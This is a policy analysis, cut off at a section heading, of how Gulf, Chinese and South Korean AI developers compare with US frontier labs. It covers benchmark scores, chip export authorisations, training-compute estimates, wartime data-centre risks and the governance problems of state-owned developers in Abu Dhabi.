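# How new frontier AI developers outside the West affect priorities for AI safety and coordination

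## Which developers outside the West are building frontier models?

Large language models are computer programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and work through longer tasks. Training the strongest models takes thousands of specialised chips. American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have led the field, but China now has many developers, and state-backed and private organisations in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia, South Korea and elsewhere have begun to train large models too. The UAE and Saudi Arabia stand out because they have ample money and energy, and the US government has started to let them buy the most advanced chips.

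AI safety is the work of preventing serious harm from AI through accident, misuse or loss of control. Whether the newer developers should change its priorities depends first on who they are and how good their models are. At the end of November 2026, no Gulf or South Korean developer has a model that ranks with the best, though a few Chinese companies come much closer. One Emirati institute trains large general-purpose models and publishes them, but the other Gulf organizations in the news mostly do other work.

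### What counts as a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that anyone has reached at the time, so a model can drop off the frontier without changing. That happens quickly. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagships from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI within ten days of one another. Developers use the word "frontier" more loosely. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, or MBZUAI (2026), called the UAE a leader in "frontier-grade AI systems" in its launch announcement for K2 Horizon, the Emirati model family described below. That claim is hard to support under the definition above.

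Most developers in the Gulf and South Korea are better described as newcomers, meaning developers outside North America and Europe that train large general-purpose models but do not yet match the leading laboratories.

News coverage of the Gulf tends to run together three activities that have little to do with one another technically.

A country that hosts data centres supplies land, electricity and buildings for compute, the processing power needed to train or run a model. In May 2025, the American and Emirati governments announced a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which they described as the largest outside the United States. An American company can run its models at such a site without the host holding the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The host can't run or alter the model itself unless somebody steals the weights or hands them over.

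Owning a stake in an AI venture is also different from building a frontier model. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund for AI, has put money into Stargate, the data-centre venture of OpenAI and its partners. Such a stake brings a share of the profits and perhaps some influence, but it doesn't provide model weights or experience in training models.

An organisation is a developer only if it trains a model. It gathers the data, runs the computation and produces its own weights, then decides what to test, what to fix and whether to publish. Faisal Al Bannai, an adviser to the UAE's president, drew a similar line for "sovereign" AI in October 2026. He argued that a technology is sovereign only if its owner can test it, modify it and keep developing it (Khaleej Times, *UAE official calls for independent AI safety checks amid rapid advances*, 2026). He also said that the UAE adopts the best closed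 models from abroad and builds open ones at home.

A developer can take a foreign model's published weights and train them further, which still takes skill but much less compute than training a model from scratch. The first K2 Think, an Emirati reasoning model from 2025, started from the weights of Qwen2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

How a developer releases a model matters as much as how it makes one. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and customers send requests to its servers. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and retrain it, and the developer cannot recall it. The developer of a fully open model also publishes the training data, code and method, so outsiders can study how the model was made and, with enough compute, reproduce it. Many models that companies call "open source" are open-weight but not fully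 open.

### The Gulf developers

**G42** is an Abu Dhabi technology group whose investors include Mubadala, the emirate's sovereign wealth fund. Its AI business is mainly infrastructure, and it is the chief Emirati partner in the five-gigawatt campus. Its model-building has centred on Jais, a family of Arabic-language models that its Inception unit started with MBZUAI in 2023. The third generation, Jais 3, came out on 15 October 2026. According to the Emirati state news agency WAM (2026), MBZUAI made it with Inception42, Inception's successor, and it consists of six open language models and a speech recogniser that handles dialects from 19 Arab countries. All of these models build on K2 Horizon. Jais 3 is therefore an Arabic adaptation of MBZUAI's work, and counting G42 as a second Emirati developer of large models from scratch would count the same effort twice.

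**The Technology Innovation Institute (TII)**, which makes the Falcon models, is a government research centre under Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council, where Al Bannai is secretary general. In 2023 it released Falcon 180B, then among the largest open-weight models. The model has 180 billion parameters, the learned numbers whose count is a rough guide to a model's size. Al Bannai said in October 2026 that TII had at first competed at the frontier of large language models, but had then turned more of its attention to smaller, specialised systems because he estimated that 70 to 80 per cent of what businesses need does not require an extremely large model.

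His remarks don't make clear whether this was a sensible choice or a polite way to leave a race that had become too expensive, but the models confirm the change. The Falcon-H1 models range from 500 million to 34 billion parameters, according to Khaleej Times, and later research versions go down to 90 million, for uses where speed and power consumption matter. So the UAE's best-known model line is no longer an attempt to reach the frontier.

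**The Institute of Foundation Models (IFM)** belongs among these developers. MBZUAI, a state-founded university in Abu Dhabi, set it up in May 2025 with offices in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris. Its main model line is called K2 and is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2 or SK Telecom's A.X K2. According to Middle East AI News, the original K2 was followed by K2 Think (32 billion parameters), K2-V2 (70 billion) and, in January 2026, K2 Think V2, which the outlet describes as fully sovereign.

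K2 Horizon, a set of six models, followed on 3 September 2026. The models range from 0.9 billion parameters, small enough for a watch, to 375 billion. The largest is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network to process each token (a word or piece of a word), in this case 23 billion parameters. This design makes a big model much cheaper to run.

MBZUAI announced that every K2 Horizon model was fully open, with weights, code, data and method. The Institute of Foundation Models states that the training data, recipe and code for the 7-billion-parameter model are public. But its *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8* says that only the final weights of the flagship model are out, and that the data, training code and intermediate versions "will be released". By that description, the smaller model is fully open, but the flagship, which matters most for capability, is so far only open-weight.

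The institute's claims about quality vary with model size in a similar way. It reports that its 7-billion-parameter model solves 70.6 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, against 50.8 per cent for Alibaba's slightly larger Qwen3.5-9B. That is a strong result if it holds up, although Alibaba has since released a newer generation. Among larger models, Alibaba's does better. The Institute of Foundation Models' *K2 Horizon 32B GGUF* reports that a version of the institute's 32-billion model scores 36.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, against 79.8 per cent for Alibaba's 27-billion model. This comparison deserves some trust because developers seldom publish results that favour a rival.

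**Humain** is Saudi Arabia's national AI company, owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund. Most of its business so far is in data centres, cloud services and large chip purchases. It also offers ALLaM, a line of Arabic models begun by the Saudi Data and AI Authority, and a chatbot that runs on them. It has large plans, but as a developer it is well behind the institute in Abu Dhabi.

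### China and South Korea

The Chinese developers are more experienced, and there are many of them. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* lists large open models from nine Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund; Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, which makes Qwen; Z.ai, which came out of Tsinghua University and makes GLM; Moonshot, a Beijing start-up that makes Kimi; and Xiaomi, best known for phones and cars, which makes MiMo. All five are companies with customers and competitors in China, whereas the main Gulf developers belong to a state university, a government research council or a sovereign wealth fund.

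Their models are also bigger. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active at a time, and Alibaba's largest open Qwen3.8 has 2.4 trillion. All five companies release open weights, but not for every model. On 16 November 2026 Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, which according to TecAdmin is available only through Alibaba's servers. A company can therefore change its release policy from one model to the next.

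South Korea is developing large models without Gulf money or China's head start. SK Telecom, the mobile operator, leads one of the teams in a government programme for "sovereign" foundation models. The team has eight organisations, including the games company Krafton, Seoul National University and the technical university KAIST (Star News Korea, 2026). SK Telecom (2025) presented the team's first model, A.X K1, in December 2025 and described it as the country's first with more than 500 billion parameters. The company trained the model on only about 1,000 graphics processors and claimed in its technical report that it beat DeepSeek in mathematics and coding, as Asia Business Daily's *SKT Elite Team's AI Model Surpasses DeepSeek... 519 Billion Parameters* reported.

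A successor, A.X K2, came in the summer of 2026 with 692 billion parameters. Money Today's *SKT unveils second-generation DOKPA model* (2026) reported a 32.2-percentage-point improvement over the first version, again based on the company's figures.

### One scale for all of them

Claims of this kind are hard to compare because each developer chooses its own tests and rivals. The most convenient common measure is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on models from all developers. Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of the index on 27 October 2026.

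The index is a weighted average of nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. In most of the tests, the model has to produce finished work. In the most heavily weighted coding test, for instance, it has to change real software, and the change counts only if it would satisfy the software's maintainers. Another test rewards correct facts and separately penalises invented ones.

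| Model | Developer | Country | Release | Score | Date and version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | US | closed | 65 | November 2026, version not stated |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | US | closed | 58 | 27 October, v5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | US | closed | 57 | 27 October, v5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | US | closed | 55 | 27 October, v5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | US | closed | 50 | 27 October, v5 |
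| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | China | open-weight | 46 | 17 November, v5.0.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | China | open-weight | 33 | 17 November, v5.0.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | China | open-weight | 32 | 17 November, v5.0.1 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | China | open-weight | 30 | 17 November, v5.0.1 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | France | open-weight | 26 | 17 November, v5.0.1 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Alibaba | China | open-weight | 20 | 17 November, v5.0.1 |
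| K2 Horizon 375B | IFM | UAE | open-weight | 18 | 17 November, v5.0.1 |
| A.X K2 | SK Telecom | South Korea | open-weight | 9 | 23 November, v5 tests |

The open-weight scores come from Artificial Analysis' comparison page for such models, *开放权重模型比较*, and the South Korean score comes from the same site's *A.X-K2*. The top score is from PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. PYMNTS does not name the version of the scale, but the score is very probably on the same one as the others, because Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, after version 5 had replaced its predecessor. The comparison page shows no Falcon, Jais or ALLaM models.

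The best Gulf model scores 28 points below the best Chinese model, which in turn trails the best American model by 19 points, if the PYMNTS figure is comparable. Moonshot is near the frontier, but the Institute of Foundation Models is not. The institute's model card describes its flagship as competitive with closed frontier models on some tasks, but the index gives little support for that claim. SK Telecom's result is even weaker, a score of 9 for a model nearly twice the size of K2 Horizon.

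Alibaba's place in the table is misleading because its 20 points belong to a small model that fits on a single powerful machine, and the comparison page gives no version 5 score for the company's largest model. On Artificial Analysis's separate Progress Index, the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8 scored 318 in November, compared with 323 for Z.ai, 324 for DeepSeek and 341 for Moonshot. The newer Qwen4-Max may be better. It ranked ninth for web-page programming on the Arena website in the last week of November, according to IT之家's weekly digest, *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). It was three points behind one of OpenAI's current models, well within the margin of error. However, Arena ranks models by users' preferences in blind votes, which is not quite what the index measures.

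The small Qwen model has 27 billion parameters in total and scores two points higher than K2 Horizon, which has 375 billion. K2 Horizon uses only 23 billion of its parameters at a time, so the two models do a similar amount of computation per token. Still, the comparison shows that a large total parameter count is weak evidence of capability.

On 25 October, two days before version 5 of the index, Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B* gave the model 31 points, far above the median of 18 for open models of its size. Its score fell to 18 under version 5, but it could have fallen without any change to the model because the tests had changed. Tests with private questions or withheld answers, which developers cannot easily prepare for, make up 60 per cent of the new index. The gap between the best closed model and the best open one grew from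 3 points to 12 at the same time.

Open models, including K2 Horizon, may have owed part of their earlier standing to familiar public tests. But the new tests also demand longer and more practical work, and the scores alone cannot separate the two explanations. The September and November scores come from different versions of the tests, and the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) notes that differences between such scores may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models.

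Even within one version, the index has limits. Artificial Analysis describes it as primarily an English-language, text-based suite and tests other languages separately. Jais 3 and A.X K2 exist in large part to serve Arabic and Korean speakers, but their index scores don't reflect how well they do so. When the developers of Jais 3 ran their own evaluation on 24 Arabic tests, its largest model led the open models at multi-step tasks. Index scores are also not proportional to ability, so a model that scores 18 is not a third as capable as one that scores 54. None of the nine tests measures how much a model would help someone build a weapon. That usually rises with general capability, but measuring it requires direct tests.

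### Why "the West" is a loose category

Here, "the West" means North America and Europe, a geographic definition that poorly describes who builds AI with whom. The Institute of Foundation Models runs one of its three laboratories in Silicon Valley, and the head of that laboratory helped present K2 Horizon, so the leading Gulf model is partly a Californian product. South Korea is a democracy and a military ally of the United States, and is grouped with China only because of geography. The UAE was one of the first eight countries in Pax Silica, an American diplomatic initiative to secure the supply chain for AI. American chip controls, by contrast, are meant to hold back Chinese developers.

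Capability also does not separate Western developers neatly from the rest. Mistral, the best-known European developer, scores below Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Xiaomi. An open model from Reflection, an American start-up, scores 18 points, the same as K2 Horizon. If trailing the leaders makes a developer relevant to safety, then some Western developers are relevant too, including Mistral in Paris and Reflection in New York.

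A more useful term is "middle power", meaning a country other than the United States and China whose money, market or position in the supply chain lets it affect AI policy. The UAE and Saudi Arabia qualify through capital and energy, and South Korea through its memory chips. France also qualifies, so the term includes Western countries. No middle power can cover the whole chain from chip design to finished model alone, and each needs something from Washington or Beijing. Abu Dhabi responds by buying foreign models, hosting foreign companies and training a model of its own, while Seoul pays teams of domestic firms and universities to build national models.

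"Non-Western developers" is therefore a poor category for policy. A rule written for them would cover both Moonshot and SK Telecom, although their models score 37 points apart on the same index. It would also leave out an American start-up whose model scores the same as Abu Dhabi's.

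## How close to the frontier can a Gulf developer get?

Abu Dhabi can now get enough chips to train a far larger model than any Gulf developer has produced. The 35,000 processors that the US government authorised for G42 in November 2025 could deliver, in three months, roughly a hundred times the computation used to train K2 Horizon. Skilled people are harder to find, and most of the computing capacity under construction will probably run American models. A Gulf developer could plausibly catch up with the better Chinese open models within a few years, but I don't expect it to overtake Anthropic or OpenAI.

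Soliman (2025) writes in *From Crude to Compute* that frontier training requires the newest chips, capital, energy, good network connections and the expertise to make thousands of chips work together. He argues that a country lacking any one of these cannot compete seriously. In December 2025 he thought the Gulf already had energy and capital but still needed chips, data centres and talent. Since then, chips have become much easier to buy, at least for the UAE, but data centres have become harder to build.

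### Chips sought, authorised and delivered

Reports about Gulf chips often confuse the numbers hoped for, permitted and delivered, which differ greatly. The preliminary agreement between the UAE and Washington in May 2025 involved 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, according to AGSI's *Renewed Indications of U.S.-Gulf AI Alignment*. G42's direct share was 20 per cent, or 100,000 a year, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*. Saudi Arabia announced a deal with Nvidia for 18,000 chips that month. Humain later spoke of 600,000 over three years, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026).

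The U.S. permitted much smaller purchases than G42 and Humain wanted. In November 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed each company to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, Nvidia's top chip at the time, subject to security and reporting conditions. G42 wanted to buy that many about every four months, and Humain about every two.

Deliveries have been slower still. *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* (Alexander, 2026) reports that Humain's chief executive posted photographs of the company's first chips in January 2026. The UAE's ambassador in Washington announced on 9 May that a first batch of chips had reached his country, according to *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (Khaleej Times, 2026). By mid-July, G42 had received only that batch, and nobody had disclosed its size.

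| Buyer | Sought or announced | Authorised | Delivered by mid-July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | 100,000 a year | up to 35,000 in November 2025; no individual licences needed since July 2026 | one batch, size undisclosed |
| Humain | 600,000 over three years | up to 35,000 in November 2025 | at least some, size undisclosed |

On 14 July 2026 the Commerce Department stopped requiring individual licences for advanced chips bought by the Emirati government, G42 and a list of American companies operating in the UAE. Just Security concludes that state-backed Emirati firms can now buy millions of chips. G42 still has to pay for them, wait for Nvidia to supply them and find buildings to house them, but American permission is no longer the main constraint. The rule did not cover Saudi Arabia, so Humain remains further behind.

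### What 35,000 chips could train

Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. To estimate what a cluster can deliver, multiply the number of chips by the speed of each, by the share of that speed that the software achieves in practice, and by the running time. For one of the two November authorisations, the assumptions are as follows:

- All 35,000 chips have arrived and work on a single training run.
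- Each chip performs 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Nvidia's specification gives 360 × 10¹⁵ for a rack of 72 chips in 16-bit arithmetic, but that figure relies on a shortcut called sparsity that large training runs seldom use. Without it, the speed halves.
- The software achieves 40 per cent of that speed, which would be good going for a team new to clusters of this size.
- The run lasts 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, without a break.

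35,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

At 30 per cent utilisation the result drops to 2.0 × 10²⁶. With 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster but harder to keep stable, it could rise to about 5.4 × 10²⁶. The Commerce Department may also have counted modules rather than single processors, since Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a module with two processors. If the permit covered 35,000 modules, the main estimate doubles.

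Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the most of any model for which it has published an estimate. G42's authorised chips could do a little over half of that work in 90 days. But Grok 4 dates from July 2025, and the flagship models of late 2026 probably took more compute to train, although their developers don't publish the figures.

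The standard approximation for training compute is 6 × active parameters × training tokens, because each active parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token and about four more when the training procedure corrects the parameter. The largest K2 Horizon model has 23 billion active parameters, so it needs about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP per trillion training tokens. This estimate assumes 20 trillion tokens, a reasonable value between the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek reported for V3 and the roughly 36 trillion Alibaba reported for Qwen3. The total for K2 Horizon is then about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese open model, has 104 billion active parameters, so the same formula and token count give a rough figure of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

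| Training run | Estimated FLOP | Time on 35,000 GB300s |
|---|---|---|
| K2 Horizon 375B | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 22 hours |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 4 days |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 165 days |

Even if K2 Horizon's training used 36 trillion tokens, G42's authorised chips could repeat it in under two days. A shortage of chips may well still have limited the model. The first batch under the new agreement reached the UAE in May 2026, and the Institute of Foundation Models released K2 Horizon in early September, so the new chips probably arrived too late to be used for much of the training. A chip shortage will be a weaker explanation for the next model's limitations.

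The Moonshot figure is more informative than the Grok one. Moonshot's model is well ahead of K2 Horizon, yet its main training run would occupy G42's authorised chips for less than a week. The formula leaves out things such as failed runs, experiments and the later stage in which a model learns by trial and error on tasks. Even if these raised Moonshot's compute use tenfold, the total would still fit comfortably within the 90 days. A Gulf developer with these chips would therefore have enough compute to match Moonshot, but it would still lack Moonshot's training data and its engineers' experience, which are much harder to import than chips.

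The developer must also get the chips. The permit went to G42, not to the Institute of Foundation Models, so someone in Abu Dhabi would have to decide to use thousands of processors for a large training run when those processors could be earning money from customers.

### Power and money

Electricity is the Gulf's strongest input. Stargate UAE is the one-gigawatt first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus. By Just Security's estimate, 35,000 Blackwell chips fill a data centre of about 100 megawatts, so the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE would hold about 70,000. In 90 days, those chips could do slightly more computation than was used to train Grok 4.

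At full capacity, the whole five-gigawatt campus could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). Running at five gigawatts all year would take about 44 terawatt-hours, which is only 6 per cent of the electricity that the six Gulf Cooperation Council countries generated in 2023.

The region also builds power plants quickly. Masdar, Abu Dhabi's renewable energy company, broke ground in October 2025 on a plant with 5.2 gigawatts of solar panels and a very large battery. The plant is due in 2027 and will mainly power data centres. Saudi Arabia has signed solar contracts at 1.1 US cents per kilowatt-hour, close to the lowest price anywhere.

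Heat offsets some of this advantage. Alexander cites figures showing that Gulf data centres draw an average of 1.8 units of electricity for every unit that reaches the computers, compared with 1.54 worldwide, mostly because of cooling. New liquid-cooled sites should waste less, and cheap power makes the waste less expensive.

Money doesn't limit the Gulf much either. Stargate UAE's first gigawatt costs about $30 billion, so a 100-megawatt cluster at the same rate would cost roughly $3 billion. Gulf sovereign wealth funds manage more than $5 trillion. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told his staff in 2025 that there was "easily $100B or more" in the Middle East and that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without it.

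His memo also shows that much of the money goes abroad. Gulf funds have bought stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral, and the UAE has promised to match its data-centre investment at home with investment in the United States. A sovereign fund that wants a return from frontier AI can buy into a company already at the frontier, which is less risky than funding a university institute to catch up.

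The war with Iran has squeezed public finances, though unevenly. In March, Alexander made rough forecasts of sizeable deficits in Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar. He thought the UAE might still run a surplus and the wealthier states' reserves far exceeded any likely loss of revenue. Three weeks into the fighting, the Abu Dhabi fund MGX confirmed a new investment in OpenAI.

### Building data centres during a war

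The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran struck all six Gulf monarchies within hours. On the second day an Iranian drone hit an Amazon Web Services data centre in Dubai, which Alexander describes as the first military attack on a major cloud provider. The strike started fires, and the fire-fighting systems flooded part of the site. Strikes near a second centre in Dubai and one in Bahrain disrupted both. Amazon had three "availability zones" in the UAE, which are groups of data centres designed to fail independently, and two of them stopped working properly. Banks and payment services had outages, and Amazon advised customers to consider moving their work out of the region.

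In April Iran's armed forces published a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and included a map. Two people confirmed the location to Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*). The site is close to Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has also been attacked. In July, after a ceasefire collapsed, Iranian missiles again hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still not back to normal in September.

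Before the war, the UAE took about 22 months on average to connect a 100-megawatt data centre, slightly less than the two years typical in the United States. That estimate comes from an economic model by two contributors to Just Security's analysis. To account for the war, they then added a six-month delay, a 10 per cent rise in construction costs excluding computing equipment, and annual insurance costing 0.5 per cent of the capital investment. With those assumptions, the return on a data centre in the UAE probably falls below that on one in the United States.

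The paper describes its assumptions as relatively conservative, which seems mostly fair. Insurance at 0.5% a year would come to $150 million annually on Stargate UAE's $30 billion, which is bearable. The delay probably does more damage, because the investor earns nothing while newer chips come onto the market. None of the three figures is a measurement, though. The model also assumes a commercial investor, who can invest in Texas instead. A government that wants a national AI model may accept a lower return.

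Later news suggests that construction could cost more than assumed. In September, six people familiar with the plans told Reuters that the UAE was redesigning the campus. Four said it would probably become a network of data centres across the country instead of a single 26-square-kilometre site. Officials were considering underground halls, with the most sensitive facilities inside mountains, and the designers were adding interceptors and jamming equipment against drones and missiles. Reuters could not establish how the changes would affect the cost or timetable. G42 said work was going as planned.

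Spreading chips over several sites hampers training more than serving customers. During training, thousands of chips must constantly exchange updates to the model, which is fastest over short cables in the same building. Clubic's *Guerre en Iran* points out that splitting a cluster between sites slows these exchanges, so the same budget buys a smaller amount of useful computation. Distance matters much less when a finished model answers questions, because each request can go to a single site. The redesign therefore makes the later phases better suited to running models than to training them. But the first gigawatt is likely to stay where it is, with some added protection. Even a tenth of it would be ample for a developer at K2 Horizon's level.

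That first phase is visibly progressing but has been slow to produce working machines. Satellite images reviewed by July suggested that construction was continuing despite the fighting. In May the ambassador promised the first 200 megawatts "very soon", but on 26 October EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still listed them as expected in 2026. Other officials have mentioned 300 or 500 megawatts for the first phase, so any announcement that it is complete should be checked against how much capacity is actually running.

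### People

Training a large model depends partly on skills that engineers learn mostly by working at laboratories that already train such models. These skills include spotting a training run that is going wrong, choosing and cleaning the data, and keeping thousands of chips busy. Gulf developers have to bring in much of this experience from abroad.

A workforce report cited by Just Security estimated that only about 15 per cent of the UAE's AI specialists had studied in the country. The share was over 50 per cent in Saudi Arabia and Singapore, nearly 70 per cent in the United States and over 90 per cent in Israel. A low share also means that the country attracts people, but it becomes a weakness in a war because foreign staff have somewhere else to go.

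The UAE received 6 per cent of the 208,000 international moves by AI specialists in a Boston Consulting Group count cited by Alexander. That was the third-highest share in the world and double the UAE's share in 2024. Saudi Arabia received about 3 per cent and had more than three arrivals for every departure. These shares are large relative to the two countries' combined 1.1 per cent of the world's AI workforce, but they date from before the war. Recruiters have since reported a sharp slump in job listings and applications in the region's technology sector, and there are many anecdotes of people leaving. Alexander considered it too early to say how many had left or whether the slump would last.

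None of these figures measures how many people have trained a model at or near the frontier, and those people matter most here. They are few everywhere, but a single team of them might be enough. The Institute of Foundation Models already avoids part of the problem by running laboratories in Silicon Valley and Paris, where it can hire researchers who would never move to Abu Dhabi. These laboratories make it less exposed to the war than a workforce survey of the UAE would suggest, but they also have to compete for staff with OpenAI, Google and Mistral in those companies' home cities.

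### What the chips will be for

Few of the Gulf's many uses for AI require it to have its own frontier model. On 2 November 2026, Abu Dhabi's national oil company, ADNOC, signed a multi-year partnership with G42 and OpenAI to use OpenAI's models in planning oil production and sales (UA.News, *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). ADNOC also has its own system, based on a 70-billion-parameter language model. ADNOC is the emirate's most important company, so if it uses OpenAI's models for its hardest planning work, a local frontier model has lost its most obvious first customer.

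G42's plans support the same conclusion. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, presents AI services as a possible export business for the UAE. Oracle is a partner in Stargate UAE, and its chairman, Larry Ellison, has said the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and business to the world's most advanced models. Those models are currently American. Saudi officials had begun to emphasise applications over training new models even before the war.

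Running models for customers brings in revenue immediately, whereas a large training run occupies the same chips for months and may produce a model that nobody prefers to OpenAI's. Abu Dhabi could still order a large run for prestige or independence, as its leaders did on a smaller scale with Falcon and K2. But G42 cannot rent out chips while they are being used for training, so it would lose more rental income the larger the run.

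### How strong is the optimistic case?

In a working paper for Rice University's Baker Institute, Alexander makes the fullest argument that the Gulf keeps its advantages. He finished the first version just before the war, then added a section on the war. He expects the region to remain a prominent actor because its rulers can decide quickly, its funds are rich, its electricity is cheap, and the war has given its rulers more reasons to want an economy that depends less on oil. He also found no announced cancellation of a domestic AI project during the first weeks of fighting.

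Alexander suggested that Washington might ease chip exports to keep its Gulf partners close, and in July it did so for the UAE. The sceptics have been more accurate about construction. Alexander wrote that confidence could return quickly if the war ended in a credible settlement, but that repeated attacks could damage it for a long time. The July strikes and the redesign of the campus are closer to the second scenario.

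Much of this dispute concerns whether the Gulf will be a good place for data centres. Soliman forecasts that the six countries could account for 5 to 10 per cent of new AI chip deployments worldwide over the next decade, but they could host those chips without any Gulf developer reaching the frontier. Alexander's main examples of models built by Gulf organisations are Arabic ones and a Hindi one from G42, which serve languages that the large American companies have neglected. Just Security accepts that high-end chips could let G42 or Humain train frontier models, but doubts that G42 has the talent and capacity of the big American cloud companies.

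The premise that the Gulf will soon produce frontier models is therefore still weak, but the reasons have changed. In late 2025 the lack of chips was reason enough to doubt it. Abu Dhabi's main obstacles are now a shortage of experienced staff and a reluctance to use scarce working capacity for training. Both could change faster than a power grid or a chip factory could be built. If the Institute of Foundation Models hired a few dozen people from a leading laboratory and received 35,000 chips for half a year, it could attempt a run on the scale of Grok 4, which would put its next model in a different class from K2 Horizon. The leading American companies would have advanced further by then, so even a successful run would more likely bring the institute level with Moonshot than with Anthropic.

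## Do Gulf developers create safety needs that other developers do not?

Gulf developers create hardly any technical safety needs that other developers do not. A model that could help someone build a weapon is as dangerous from Abu Dhabi as from San Francisco, and developers in both places train and test models with much the same methods. There is a stronger case that Gulf institutions create distinct needs. In Abu Dhabi, a few officials control the main developers, oversee the rules for AI and run departments that use it, and their government has close ties to both the United States and China.

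Four features of the Gulf could create special risks: state ownership of the developers, foreign companies' models running on local machines, the Arabic language, and a position between the United States and China. Each is evidence of distinct safety needs only if developers in the United States, Europe or China don't face the same risk.

### State ownership

Suppose a developer's own tests show that a new model is dangerous, but the management wants to release it anyway. At a private company, people the management doesn't control could try to stop the release, though they won't always succeed. Investors could withhold money, employees could resign and talk to the press, and a regulator or court could step in where the law allows it.

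In Abu Dhabi, one circle of people holds most of the equivalent positions. The emirate's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council has driven AI regulation and investment, according to Abu Dhabi Media Office's *In his capacity as Ruler of Abu Dhabi, UAE President issues resolution*. The president enlarged the council from six members to eleven in October 2025. Middle East AI News' *Two new members added to Abu Dhabi AI and technology council* lists some of the members' other jobs, many of which are at the companies and institutes that the council oversees.

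| Council member | Other posts |
|---|---|
| Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed (chairman) | UAE national security adviser; chairman of G42 and of the investment fund MGX |
| Khaldoon Al Mubarak (secretary general) | head of Mubadala, which has invested in G42; vice chair of MGX; chairman of MBZUAI's trustees |
| Peng Xiao | chief executive of G42 |
| Faisal Al Bannai | head of the research council that runs TII |
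| Ahmed Al Kuttab | chairman of the department that modernises Abu Dhabi's government; board member of TII's parent council |
| Humaid Abushibs | president of the UAE Accountability Authority |

Abushibs's main job is to check on public bodies, so he is the closest thing to an independent member. The others would have to judge models from organisations they run or fund.

The government is also a major customer, and it wants to be the world's first "fully AI-native" government by 2027. G42 plans to put AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) into government services, healthcare and finance, according to Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs G42 Board of Directors meeting*. An official who found a serious fault in such a system would be delaying his own government's programme.

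Al Bannai has said that the builder of a model shouldn't be solely responsible for declaring it safe. Khaleej Times reported that when an interviewer asked him in October 2026 about a government that is investor, regulator, customer and builder at once, he acknowledged the tension but said nobody would wait for a perfect formula.

This concentration of power has one advantage. If Sheikh Tahnoon became convinced that a model was too dangerous, he could probably stop it within a day, without a fight with shareholders. A state fund can also afford to lose the revenue. The danger is that safety depends on whether he and a few colleagues hear the warnings and believe them.

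Misuse by a model's owner is harder to prevent than a careless release, because the person who would have to stop it is the one who ordered it. AI Now Institute's *Beyond Techwashing* (2024) describes G42 as an arm of the state and notes its ties to ToTok, a messaging app that critics accused of serving Emirati surveillance. One of the app's creators defended it. The essay also cites a law that forbids people to send government information to any organisation without a licence, and a newspaper that sacked most of its staff in 2022 after it reported on discontent over fuel prices. An employee who learned that a model was helping to track dissidents would therefore have few safe ways to report it.

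Governments also disagree about what counts as misuse. The European Union's AI Act bans live biometric surveillance of the public in most circumstances. Gulf states consider such tools essential to internal security, according to *Trump's AI thaw*, an analysis from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. A safety test that measures how well a model recognises faces can't settle whether the police should use it.

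### What happens when governments regulate themselves

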